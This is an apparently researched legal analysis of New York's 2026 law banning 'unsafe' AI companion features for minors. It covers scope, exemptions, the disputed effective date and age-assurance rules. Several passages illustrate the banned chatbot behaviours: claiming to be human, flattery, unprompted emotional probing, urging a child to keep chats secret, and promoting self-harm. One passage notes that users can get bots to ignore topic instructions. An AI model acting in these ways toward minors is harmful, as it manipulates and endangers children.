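# Enforcement of New York's AI companion law for minors

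## What does the New York law forbid, and which chatbots does it cover?

Article 48 of New York's General Business Law restricts the AI chatbots that companies may offer to people under 18 and to anyone whose age the company has not checked. These chatbots may not have any of twelve "unsafe" features, such as posing as a human or producing sexually explicit text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and its text sets an effective date of 1 January 2027. Attorney General Letitia James's office will enforce it. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Gonzalez introduced it in January after developing it with James's office and Common Sense Media, a child-safety advocacy group, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. The Assembly passed it unanimously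 on 5 June, a few days after the Senate, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

The sponsors and the governor argued for the law mainly by citing the deaths of teenagers. At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Hochul said the chatbot was "actively encouraging him to end his own life", as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bores had told colleagues in June that they had to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant. Chatbot use is also very common among teenagers. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of 13-to-17-year-olds had tried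 an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A RAND study in the same article found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. None of these figures measures harm, and the RAND figure counts general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini together with companion apps such as Character.AI.

### Which products, companies and users

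Section 1800 of the final print, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines the law's central term, "covered AI companion", as a generative AI system with a natural language interface, written or spoken, that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition does not depend on companionship or on how a company markets the product, so the term is a poor guide to which systems the law covers.

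ChatGPT appears to meet every element of the definition. It uses a generative model to write its answers, people type or talk to it, and it adjusts each reply to what they have written so far. The same goes for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A company could still argue that the word "companion" narrows the definition, and no court has ruled on this because the law is not yet in force. The argument looks weak. Under the definition's last sentence, the term "includes but is not limited to" an AI companion in the narrower sense of Article 47, New York's 2025 law on the subject, so lawmakers plainly meant to cover a wider class.

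The drafting history also suggests that the law covers general-purpose chatbots. Earlier versions of the bill used the name "advanced chatbot", and lawmakers changed that name without changing the scope. The definition that CCIA (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, quoted in a July letter asking Hochul for a veto is almost word for word the one she signed. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet on an earlier version, explains the scope by saying that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companion apps, and that the general ones "can produce the same types of harm". Opponents also read the definition broadly. CCIA listed AI tutors, language apps and research tools. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a statewide business lobby, added voice assistants, coding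 assistants and customer service bots. Press accounts that mention only companion chatbots, such as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), could lead parents to think that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT.

The duties fall on the "operator", meaning the person or business that "provides a covered AI companion to a user". The definition also includes members, affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. OpenAI is clearly an operator, since it provides ChatGPT directly to users. It is less clear whether a company that only supplies a model to another business is one. Suppose a toy maker builds a talking bear and pays an AI company for access to the model that writes the bear's lines. The toy maker provides the bear to the child, while the AI company provides a component to the toy maker. The toy maker cannot be a "covered user" because it acts as an operator.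 On that reading, the model supplier is not an operator and has no duties under Article 48.

Two pieces of wording support this reading. Article 47 applies to anyone who "operates for or provides" an AI companion, while Article 48 uses only "provides". Section 1800 also separately defines an "AI model" as a component of an information system, whereas a covered AI companion is a system with an interface that a person can talk to. In May, the Business Council complained that the bill's definition of "responsible party" would cover upstream model developers and cloud providers. In the final print, that phrase means an operator or an individual who controls an operator's compliance, and no later section uses it.

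The supplier is still at legal risk because the law does not define "provides." The attorney general could argue that a company whose servers generate every line the child hears provides the companion jointly with the toy maker. A supplier that owns part of the toy maker would be in an even weaker position, because the law refers to affiliates and beneficial owners.

A "covered user" is someone using a covered AI companion in New York who is not acting for an operator. A "minor" is anyone under 18; CCIA had asked for 13, the age in the federal children's privacy law. A "covered minor" is a covered user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor. Section 1801 lets an operator offer an unsafe feature only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator has used an approved method of age assurance to establish this. A company therefore cannot avoid the restrictions by not asking users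 their age. Every New Yorker starts with the restricted version of a chatbot, and adults get the rest once the operator has established that they are adults. For those adults Article 48 forbids nothing, so other laws would have to deal with a chatbot that promotes suicide.

### The twelve unsafe features

Section 1800(8) lists twelve "design features", lettered (a) to (l). A feature is unsafe if it produces the listed behaviour "at any point" in an interaction. The list has no headings, but the features fall fairly naturally into four groups.

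Four features concern pretended humanity or a pretended relationship:

- (a) suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions, whether as a real person or as a fictional character
- (b) stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure
- (g) deceiving minors about the chatbot's being a machine without feelings
- (h) any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, once the attorney general has named it in a regulation

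A chatbot would break these rules, for example, by telling a minor, "I'm Maya, I'm seventeen too, and I missed you all day." The ban covers role-play even when the child knows that Maya is made up, because paragraph (a) extends to fictional characters. It would not cover a short story about Maya, since nothing in the story suggests that the chatbot is her. Paragraph (b) goes beyond the boyfriends and girlfriends Hochul spoke of at the signing and also covers a chatbot that presents itself as the user's therapist, coach or teacher. Paragraph (g) applies if an output has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, expressly including "credulous and unthinking" ones, so the state need not prove that a child was actually deceived. Paragraph (h), on its most natural reading, forbids nothing until the attorney general writes a regulation. The Business Council objected that it would make compliance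 a moving target.

Another four concern emotional style:

- (c) giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, whether or not the user asked
- (d) flattery or sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear
- (e) asking emotional questions, or commenting on the user's emotions, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- (k) pursuing the user's continued engagement at the expense of the chatbot's own safety guardrails

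A chatbot might tell a child, for example, "That's the cleverest question I've heard all week. You seem lonely tonight, though. Are you?" The praise falls under (d), and the question falls under (e) if the child had not brought up loneliness. If a child writes "I feel lonely," the chatbot is allowed to respond about loneliness.

These are the rules most likely to catch ordinary chatbot behaviour, and revisions to the bill loosened some and tightened others. An earlier version treated the pronouns "I", "my" and "me" as unsafe, and the Business Council pointed out that this would stop a shopping assistant from saying "I found three options for you." The final print has no pronoun ban, so that sentence is now allowed, but "I love the second one" would still be a personal opinion. The flattery rule became stricter. The wording that CCIA criticised covered only flattery that a chatbot put ahead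 of the user's safety, and the enacted paragraph (d) has no such qualifier. *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) describes the ban as one on people-pleasing replies "built to keep kids engaged", but the statute does not contain that limit either. Paragraph (k) holds a chatbot to its own guardrails, so a product with few guardrails has few ways to break the rule.

Paragraph (f) bars a chatbot from using information about the user's physical or mental health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if it got the information from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Information from a session that ended ten minutes ago is therefore already off limits. To take an invented example, a chatbot would breach (f) by saying, "You told me last week about your asthma, so I left the sprints out of this training plan," because the paragraph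 has no exception for helpful uses. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, but (f) forbids only using the information, and storing it is not in itself a breach. The paragraph also covers only information that came from the user, so it does not apply to a note entered by a parent or school. Some ordinary settings are hard to classify, such as a saved preference for large print, which may reveal a visual impairment.

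The remaining three features concern dangerous content:

- (i) endorsing, promoting or facilitating self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, or the use of drugs or alcohol where that use is illegal or amounts to abuse
- (j) encouraging the user to keep the conversations secret, to self-isolate, or to avoid help from licensed professionals or appropriate adults
- (l) producing, describing or facilitating sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

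A reply such as "Don't tell your mother about our talks, she would only make you stop" would fall under (j). CCIA warned that the self-isolation clause could stop a chatbot from repeating basic public health advice. Read literally, the clause might cover telling a child with measles to stay home, though the attorney general seems unlikely to bring that case. More surprisingly, the enacted version of (i) omits promoting "physical harm to others" and illegal activity, both of which Common Sense Media's May fact sheet listed among the banned features. A chatbot that urged a fifteen-year-old to hurt a classmate would therefore not break (i), though it might break other laws.

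### The three exemptions

Section 1801(2) exempts chatbots that a company makes available "solely" for one of three purposes: (1) customer service, which includes information about a business's products; (2) efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance; or (3) a business's internal purposes or employee productivity. The first two exemptions, but not the third, also require that the chatbot "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".

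The research exemption was a late addition. An earlier print from the New York State Senate contained only the customer service and internal-use exemptions. Its internal-use exemption also covered the systems of state and local government agencies, whereas the final version refers only to a "business entity".

Under the off-topic condition, a shop's help bot is exempt if it tracks parcels, explains the returns policy, and answers anything else by saying that it can only help with orders. It loses the exemption if it will also write a poem or chat about football. The bot must be "unable" to respond off topic, but many shops build such bots by instructing a general model to stay on topic, and users can often get a model to ignore such instructions. Whether a bot that usually refuses counts as "unable" will depend on how strictly the attorney general and the courts read the word. A bot without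 the exemption is still legal, but it must do without the twelve unsafe features for anyone whose age the shop has not checked. A bot that reports on parcels has little need of those features.

Homework tutors are the most contested case. The Business Council complained that the bill had no exemption for education, and the enacted text still has none. A tutor that only handles algebra might qualify as "research or technical assistance", though tutoring doesn't clearly fit either term. A tutor for every school subject is much less likely to qualify, because it has to discuss novels, history and health class, and it is hard to say what would fall outside its purpose.

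Without an exemption, the tutor can still teach, but it cannot call itself the pupil's teacher. The Business Council's example, "I think you did a great job on that answer", would probably count as a personal opinion, while "That answer is correct" would not. CCIA wrote that the ban would "effectively eliminate AI tutoring with adaptive personalization". That seems overstated, because a record that a pupil keeps getting fractions wrong is not health information and hardly counts as a personal matter. CCIA had a stronger argument about special education, where a good tutor may need to remember a pupil's disability and may use emotional engagement to keep the pupil working.

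A general assistant fails the off-topic condition because it is designed to discuss anything. The same model is still exempt under the internal-use exemption when a company gives it to staff for drafting and coding, whatever else it can discuss. If the model's maker offers it to the public in New York, the maker has to check ages or remove the unsafe features.

### Where the user must be

The law applies only when the user is physically in New York. Under section 1805, Article 48 covers conduct that occurs "in whole or in part" in the state, and conduct counts as wholly outside the state if the user is physically elsewhere. The user's home address and the company's headquarters do not matter. The law therefore covers a California company that serves a teenager in Buffalo, but not that teenager's conversations while on holiday in New Jersey. It also protects a New Jersey teenager during a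 visit to Manhattan. A Manhattan company has no duties under Article 48 to a child in Texas.

CCIA predicted that the bill would push minors towards foreign companion apps "outside U.S. jurisdiction". The text covers those apps too, since the attorney general may sue a person "within or outside the state" over a user in New York. But it is much harder to collect money from a company with no American presence or make it comply, so CCIA's concern has some merit.

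### Article 47, the older companion law

New York already had a law on AI companions when Hochul signed this one. Article 47 was part of a 2025 budget bill and has been in force since 5 November 2025 (Cunningham, Witt and Acheson, 2026, *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*). It covers users of every age but far fewer products than the new law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering past interactions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify. The definition excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which arguably exempts general assistants. The new law, Article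 48, uses the same definition without those exclusions and sets its own, stricter exemptions.

Article 47 imposes two duties on operators:

- The companion must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write and for referring those users to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* reproduces the provision).
- The operator must tell users clearly that they are not communicating with a human. As the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) has it, the notice comes at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

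The attorney general enforces both duties. The New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025) allows court orders and civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day, and the money goes to the state's suicide prevention fund. Article 48 instead sets a maximum of $25,000 per violation.

Article 47 and the new Article 48 both apply, and an operator can obey both. Section 1804(3) provides that Article 48 does not supersede, amend or repeal Article 47. CCIA argued that the new bill conflicted with Article 47 and amounted to "scrapping good-faith safety work", but the final text does not support that claim. A conflict is most likely when a child in distress talks to a chatbot, because Article 47 requires a crisis referral and paragraph (e) of the new list forbids unprompted emotional content. But paragraph (e) allows a referral that follows a message about suicide, because the referral is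 a direct response to that message.

The traits that make a product an AI companion under Article 47, especially unprompted emotional questions and the use of remembered personal matters, are also things Article 48 forbids a chatbot to do with a minor. Once Article 48 takes effect, a company therefore cannot lawfully offer a child in New York a product that meets the Article 47 definition unless it removes those traits. A reminder every three hours that the chatbot is an AI satisfies the notice duty in Article 47, but it is no defence under Article 48 if the chatbot acts as a minor's best friend between reminders. The Business Council objected that a chatbot could say "I am an AI" at every turn and still expose its operator to a suit, and that remains true of the enacted text.

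## Does the law take effect in January or June 2027?

As the law stands, Article 48 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general's office has reportedly given the date as June 2027. The most likely explanation is that Governor Hochul and legislative leaders agreed on a delay when she signed the bill, and that the legislature has not yet passed the delay.

The 1 January 2027 start date comes from section 3 of the signed bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The same section lets the attorney general write any necessary regulations before the law starts. The start date is only 65 days after the signing, which left little time for new rules because New York's ordinary procedure gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. But section 1804 sets fallback standards for checking ages, so companies would have duties on 1 January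 even if the attorney general had written no rules.

### The evidence for each date

Most press coverage gives the January date, including articles by the Associated Press, Yanes in Newsday, and LaCasse, who wrote for an association of privacy professionals and noted how little time companies had to prepare. *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026), from FingerLakes1.com, a local news site in upstate New York, also gives 1 January. All four articles came out on the day of the signing, and the reporters probably took the date from the bill, so even together they are weak evidence against a later change.

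The evidence for June is thinner, but it traces to the office that will enforce the law. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new AI enforcement unit, ASSET. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) reported that James listed the chatbot law, "scheduled to take effect in June 2027", among the laws her office can use. Three weeks earlier, the same site had given the effective date as January.

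The reporter seems unlikely to have confused the chatbot law with New York's RAISE Act, which covers the developers of the most advanced AI models and also starts on 1 January 2027, because the article gives the RAISE Act its correct January date and the chatbot law a different one. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), on the same announcement, also gives the January date for the RAISE Act but no date for the chatbot law, so it neither confirms nor contradicts June.

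The June date was circulating before James's announcement. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), published two days after the signing, mentions a news story that gave the date as 1 June 2027, which the website could not reconcile with the bill. It also notes that Hochul's press release said only that the restrictions would apply "in the coming months". That phrase fits either January or June, although a press office would normally include a firm date if it were nine weeks away.

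Bot Mutiny found a better clue on the State Senate's page for the bill, which lists an "approval memo.6". An approval memorandum is a statement that a New York governor may file when signing a bill. Most bills do not get one. Article 48 became chapter 368 of the laws of 2026, so it was roughly the 368th bill to become law that year. If the memoranda are also numbered in order, Hochul had written only six by then, or about one for every sixty new laws. She evidently had something to add about this bill, and governors most often use these memoranda to record changes that the legislature has promised to make.

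None of this coverage quotes the memorandum, so its contents, including any new date, are unconfirmed. Bot Mutiny had not read the memorandum and warned that it might change the date. The text of an amendment to chapter 368 has not surfaced either. Any agreement could also cover the list of unsafe features or the rules on checking ages, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

Other explanations fit less well. Someone could have mistakenly copied the start date from an earlier version of the bill. But Hoodline (2026) reported in June that the law would take effect 180 days after the governor signed it, and 180 days from 28 October is 26 April 2027, which matches neither date. James might also plan to delay enforcement until June, but FingerLakes1.com reported June as the date the law takes effect, and the attorney general cannot change that date, only decline to bring cases. An error in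 the announcement or the article is still possible, though the news story that Bot Mutiny saw in October makes it less likely.

### How a chapter amendment works

New Yorkers call a follow-up bill of this kind a chapter amendment, because it amends a numbered chapter of the year's laws. The practice exists because the governor cannot edit a bill. Outside the budget, she can only sign the whole text or veto it. If she likes most of a bill but not all of it, a chapter amendment lets her sign it now and have the rest changed later. The process usually runs as follows:

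1. Both houses pass a bill and send it to the governor, often months after the vote.
2. The governor's staff negotiate changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders. The governor has the stronger hand, because she can veto the bill if they refuse.
3. The governor signs the original bill, word for word as the legislature passed it, and may record the agreement in an approval memorandum.
4. Once the legislature is back in session, usually in January, the sponsors introduce a new bill containing the agreed changes. Both houses have to pass it.
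5. The governor signs the second bill, and only then does the text of the law change.

Between the third step and the fifth, the enacted law differs from the version everyone involved expects. During that period, an official who knows about the agreement may give a different date from a reporter who reads the signed bill. This would explain why both January and June appear in coverage of Article 48.

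The agreement is political and has no legal force. New York elected a new legislature in November 2026, and its members could reject the delay or ask for something in return. Legislators rarely break such agreements, because they will need the governor's signature on other bills. A delay would also probably pass easily if the sponsors asked for one, since the Assembly approved Article 48 unanimously and few members are likely to oppose a five-month delay.

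### The RAISE Act as a precedent

The RAISE Act went through this process a year earlier. It requires the largest AI developers to write safety protocols for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Bores, who co-sponsored the chatbot law, sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly.

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Hochul signed that version, S6953B, in December after negotiating changes, which became law only through a second bill in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *New York to require ‘warning labels’ for social media* describes this procedure slightly inaccurately when it reports that she used her executive powers "to rework versions of the bill" before signing, to bring it closer to California's law.

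The RAISE Act's amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It also delayed the law's start to 1 January 2027. The original bill would have taken effect in March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it. A chapter amendment that delays Article 48 by five months, a shorter delay than the RAISE Act's, would therefore not be unusual.

Article 48 will be harder to amend before it takes effect than the RAISE Act was. With the RAISE Act, the ninety days gave legislators most of the winter to pass the amendment before companies had any duties. Article 48 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the legislature's regular session doesn't open until 6 January. Unless Hochul or the legislative leaders call members back in December, legislators cannot pass an amendment before the law takes effect.

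### What happens if the amendment comes late

If the legislature passed a delay in early February and Hochul signed it on 20 February, Article 48 would be in force as originally signed from 1 January until then, including its ban on unsafe features for minors and for users whose age has not been checked. The attorney general could sue over violations, and section 1802 would require her to run a public complaints website. Article 47, the older companion law, would continue to apply throughout.

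If a chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old in Albany on 15 January that it missed her, and its maker has never checked her age, the maker has broken the law as it stands that day. The legislature's wording of the amendment would mainly determine whether the attorney general could still seek a penalty after 20 February.

Chapter amendments often end with a clause that makes them take effect on the same date as the law they amend. With that clause, the June date would replace the January one from the start, and the company would probably be treated as having had no duty on 15 January. The legislature can generally do this because it would be giving up penalties owed to the state, not punishing anyone for conduct that was legal at the time.

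If the amendment applied only from the day Hochul signed it, the company would be in a weaker position. Section 93 of New York's General Construction Law, which sets default rules for reading statutes, preserves penalties incurred before a law is repealed. The company could reply that a postponement is not a repeal. It is hard to be sure how a court would rule, but the state would have a reasonable case for penalties covering the seven weeks before she signed. It would have a much weaker case for a court order to stop the conduct, since such an order applies to future conduct, which would be legal again until June.

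James's office is unlikely to bring such a case. If it has told the public that the law starts in June, a lawsuit over conduct in January would look unfair, and a judge would have good reason to keep the penalty small. But a company that relied on the announcement would still be taking a risk. New York courts seldom excuse a defendant from a statute because an official gave out the wrong date, and the office could change its mind if a child came to serious harm in January. It could also sue months later, even if it took no action during the winter.

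A cautious company would therefore plan for 1 January. It would not need a finished age-checking system by then, because the law requires age checks only for users who get the unsafe features. The company could switch those features off for everyone in New York and restore them for adults once it had a lawful way to check ages. Some adults would dislike losing the features for a few months, but the company could restore them in a day if the delay became law. It would also avoid building an expensive system around rules that the amendment might change.

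A company that waits for June is assuming that the agreement exists, that the new legislature will honour it and that the amendment will apply retroactively from 1 January. The first two are likely. The third is hard to judge before a bill appears. The bill's final section will be the first place to check, because New York bills normally set their effective dates there.

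## How must a company find out whether a user is a minor?

A company has to check a user's age only if it wants to offer that user one of the twelve unsafe features. Section 1801(1) then sets two conditions, and the company must meet both:

- (a) the user "is not a covered minor"
- (b) the company has used a permitted method to determine this

Under condition (a) alone, a company would benefit from never asking about age. It would have hardly any covered minors, because only users it knows to be under 18 count. Condition (b) removes that advantage. A company that never asks has used no method to determine age, so it fails (b) for every user, including adults. For example, it breaks the law if it lets a 40-year-old in Queens chat with a flirtatious character without first checking his age.

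Lawyers at Fox Rothschild, a US law firm, read the bill the same way. They noted that most state companion laws protect minors only if the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18. New York's bill keeps the phrase "actual knowledge" but, they wrote, "effectively shifts the burden toward affirmative age assurance", so the company must establish that a user is an adult.

A court would probably reject a company's argument that it satisfied (b) by searching its own records and finding nothing to show that the user is a child. The argument has some basis in the text. Read literally, (b) requires a company to determine only that the user is not a *covered* minor, meaning that the company does not know the user to be a child. But that reading would leave (b) with no effect, and section 1804 describes what the company needs as a determination of the user's "minor or adult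 status".

The knowledge standard still matters, but mainly to a company that checks a user's age properly and gets the wrong answer.

### The interim rules in section 1804

Article 48 borrows its permitted methods from Article 45, the SAFE for Kids Act, which is New York's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. The attorney general's rules under that act start on 25 January 2027, more than three weeks after the date on which Article 48 takes effect as enacted. Section 1804(1) covers the gap. Until the rules are in force, a company must use a "reasonable age assurance method", and the New York State Senate's final print attaches these requirements:

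- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention, such as a child holding up a parent's driving licence.
- It must reasonably minimise how much of the collected information the company keeps.
- The company may take a user's word about age only if the user claims to be a minor.
- The company must offer more than one method.
- At least one method must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company.

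Under the third requirement, a company can rely on the birth year a user enters to treat her as a minor (2011, for example), but not to treat her as an adult (1985, for example).

The text of the last requirement offers a choice, so a company could satisfy it with two ID-based methods if, in one of them, an outside firm inspected the licence and told the chatbot company only that the user was over 18. Summaries tend to make the requirement sound stricter. LaCasse wrote that one method must not rely on a government-issued ID. Assembly Member Bores told colleagues much the same in the June debate, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026), an AI-written summary that misspells his name.

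Under section 1804(2), the company must also delete information collected for the age check "immediately after an attempt" to determine age, and may not use it for anything else, such as advertising or training a model. The only exception is for information it needs to keep to comply with another state or federal rule. This duty is in a separate subdivision from the interim standards and has no end date, so it continues after they lapse.

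The interim standards might govern for only 24 days, from 1 to 24 January, and may never apply if the legislature moves Article 48 to June. But section 1804(1) applies to the extent that rules under Article 48 "or" the SAFE age rules are not in effect, so a company could argue that the interim standards remain in force until both sets of rules exist. On that reading, the loose interim standards could last forever, because the attorney general doesn't have to write rules under Article 48. However, section 1801 expressly refers companies to the SAFE rules. The better reading is that the interim standards fill whatever gap remains. They would also return if a court blocked the SAFE rules.

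### The attorney general's SAFE for Kids rules

The SAFE rules are final. Attorney General James released them on 28 July 2026, and PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026) listed the main ways for a user to pass: a government ID, an image or video, or a cross-check of an email address and phone number. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's guide, sorts the permitted methods into three categories:

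- *Verification* confirms age from identification or an official record.
- *Estimation* analyses a physical or behavioural trait, for example in a selfie or a voice recording.
- *Inference* draws a conclusion from other verified information, such as activity on the platform or the history of an email address.

The rules leave the technology to the company and regulate the results. An accredited third party must test and certify each method every year. The method must detect at least 98% of attempts to cheat it, and it may wrongly classify only a limited share of minors as adults. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the limits:

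| Age of the minor | Largest share a method may wrongly clear as adult |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

These percentages exclude inconclusive checks and people who refuse to supply data. The limits loosen with age because it is far easier to tell a 9-year-old from an adult by face or browsing history than to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

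The SAFE rules are stricter than the interim standards about government ID but looser about how many methods a company must offer. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* reports that at least one method must not require a government ID, and that the same applies to appeals. A method that requires one doesn't count, even if the user stays anonymous to the company. Companies generally don't have to offer several methods, which KGI's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, a commentary from a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, notes with some regret. A chatbot company that uses only a selfie check would therefore fail the interim standards on 10 January but might comply with the SAFE rules on 25 January, if the check is certified.

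It is less certain how much of the SAFE rulebook applies to chatbots. Section 1801 refers to "methods that are permissible" under Article 45 and its regulations. The accuracy limits and the annual certificate determine whether a method is permissible, so they almost certainly carry over. The right to appeal and the record-keeping duties are harder to describe as part of a method, so they may not. Parental consent does not carry over. Under the SAFE for Kids Act, a parent can approve an addictive feed for a child, but Article 48 has no such exception.

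Record-keeping duties may also conflict with the duty to delete. Inside Privacy reports that social media companies must keep a record of each attempted check, its date, the method that worked and the user's age status for at least five years, and test results and certificates for ten. If those duties apply to a chatbot company, they fall within the deletion rule's exception for other legal requirements, so the company would erase the selfie and keep the entry "adult, 3 February, facial estimate". If they do not apply, the company has to argue that the entry is a result of the check and not information "collected" for it. That argument seems sound, since otherwise the company would have to check the same adult at every visit.

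The attorney general could settle these questions with rules under section 1803, which lets her add to the permitted methods and restate the duty to delete. No proposed rules under Article 48 had appeared by early December 2026. Because ordinary rules require a 60-day comment period, one proposed now could not be final by 1 January, though an emergency rule could.

### Four users

A company that doesn't know a user's age doesn't have to check it, provided that the unsafe features are off. For example, someone in Albany can open the chatbot without an account and get help with a cover letter, and the company commits no violation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) recommended this arrangement for social media in its comments on the draft SAFE rules. It wanted companies to turn restricted features off for everyone and to check age only when a user asks to turn them on.

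A second user says she is 15. The company may believe her without further evidence and must keep the unsafe features off. If she is actually an adult, she can take a proper age check later. Her statement matters most if the company had already cleared her as an adult, because the company may now have actual knowledge that she is a minor. The draft SAFE rules of September 2025 treated a minor's own declaration as actual knowledge if the company could reasonably associate it with a user, according to Kelley Drye's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe* (2025). A birth date on a sign-up form clearly fits. A remark during a conversation, such as "I'm 15 and my maths teacher hates me", is harder to classify because an employee may never read it.

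The third user is an adult who refuses every age check. She can keep using the restricted version of the chatbot for as long as she likes, because Article 48 does not require her to prove anything or require the company to shut her out.

She probably cannot use a provision in the SAFE rules that helps some adults whose age checks are inconclusive. Under that provision, KGI explains, a company may presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other actual knowledge that the user is a minor. PRIVO's *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act*, from a company that sells age checks, adds that the user must first have completed all the required methods, which someone who won't take a selfie has not done. It is also doubtful that chatbot companies can use the presumption at all, because section 1801 requires a determination and an inconclusive result hardly counts as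 one.

The fourth user is a minor whom the company wrongly cleared. He is 16, but a certified method estimates from his selfie that he is an adult, so the company turns on the full chatbot. The company meets both conditions because it used a permitted method and does not know that he is a minor. It does not violate section 1801 even if the chatbot tells him that it loves him. If the company had relied on a date-of-birth box, it would have violated the section the first time the chatbot told him that.

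The protection ends when the company learns his age, perhaps from his mother's complaint. He is then a covered minor, and the company must switch the features off, with no grace period under Article 48. Regulators evidently expect such corrections, since the SAFE rules require companies to keep a monthly count of users they reclassify from adult to minor. But "actual knowledge" normally requires more than clues that would have made a careful person suspect he was a minor, so a few questions about tenth-grade chemistry would probably not be enough.

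A shared device is a harder case. Suppose a father passes the age check on the family tablet and his 12-year-old daughter then uses it. Citizen Portal reports that in the Assembly debate, Bores used the analogy of user accounts to explain that the requirement applies to whoever is interacting with the tool, not just the person who set it up. On that view, the daughter is a separate user whom the company never checked, and the company fails condition (b) even though it doesn't know she exists. A court might be reluctant to reach that result if the company had taken reasonable steps, such as providing separate profiles with a passcode.

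### What happens when the checks make mistakes

Suppose 100,000 New Yorkers take an age check to unlock the full chatbot, and 10% of them are minors. The check misses 5% of the minors and flags 8% of the adults as minors. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Group | Users | Position under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged as minors | 9,500 | Restricted chatbot only |
| Minors cleared as adults | 500 | No violation until the company learns the user's age, if the method was a permitted one |
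| Adults cleared as adults | 82,800 | All features lawful |
| Adults flagged as minors | 7,200 | Restricted chatbot, with no right under Article 48 to the rest |

The method flags 16,700 people, and 43% of them are adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one in this example, so even a modest error rate among adults produces many false flags. A wrongly flagged adult could try another method, if the company offers one, or appeal, if the SAFE appeals process applies to chatbots.

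The company has little legal reason to help those 7,200 people. Every minor it mistakes for an adult could become the subject of a lawsuit, while wrongly flagging an adult does not violate Article 48. KGI makes a similar criticism of the SAFE rules, which require testers to measure how often a method rejects adults but set no maximum. A company can therefore pass with a method that rejects many adults. The main check on this is the risk of annoying customers, which may matter a good deal to a company that charges adults a monthly subscription.

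Whether a 5% miss rate would satisfy the SAFE limits depends on which minors the method misses. Suppose the 10,000 minors include 1,000 aged 8 to 13, 3,000 aged 14 or 15, 3,000 aged 16 and 3,000 aged 17. The limits would let a method mistake 10, 60, 240 and 450 of them for adults, respectively, or 760 in all. A 5% miss rate, or 500 minors, could therefore be acceptable, although the rules also impose a "total accuracy minimum". But if 100 of the 500 were 14 or 15, the method would fail, because it would have missed 3.3% of that group.

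Offering a choice of methods can let more minors through. If each method independently misses 5% of minors, and a minor flagged by one can try a second, then 9.75% get through, nearly twice as many as with one method. KGI warned about this kind of gap because the SAFE rules require testing each method separately, not the whole system a user passes through. It also questioned the 98% standard for detecting attempts to cheat. A method may catch 98% of printed photographs but far fewer AI-generated faces, so its score depends on which tricks the testers try.

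The SAFE limits are legal maximums, so they do not measure how well any product performs. Certification reports will have to record how often a method clears minors, rejects adults, gives no clear answer or misses an attempt to cheat. However, KGI notes that the rules do not require anyone to publish these reports, so outsiders may learn little about the error rates. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the attorney general's office has argued that the spread of age checks on Instagram and other platforms "demonstrates the technical and financial feasibility" of the methods. That spread is good evidence that large companies can run and pay for such checks, but it does not establish how often the checks are wrong.

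### The objections to age checks

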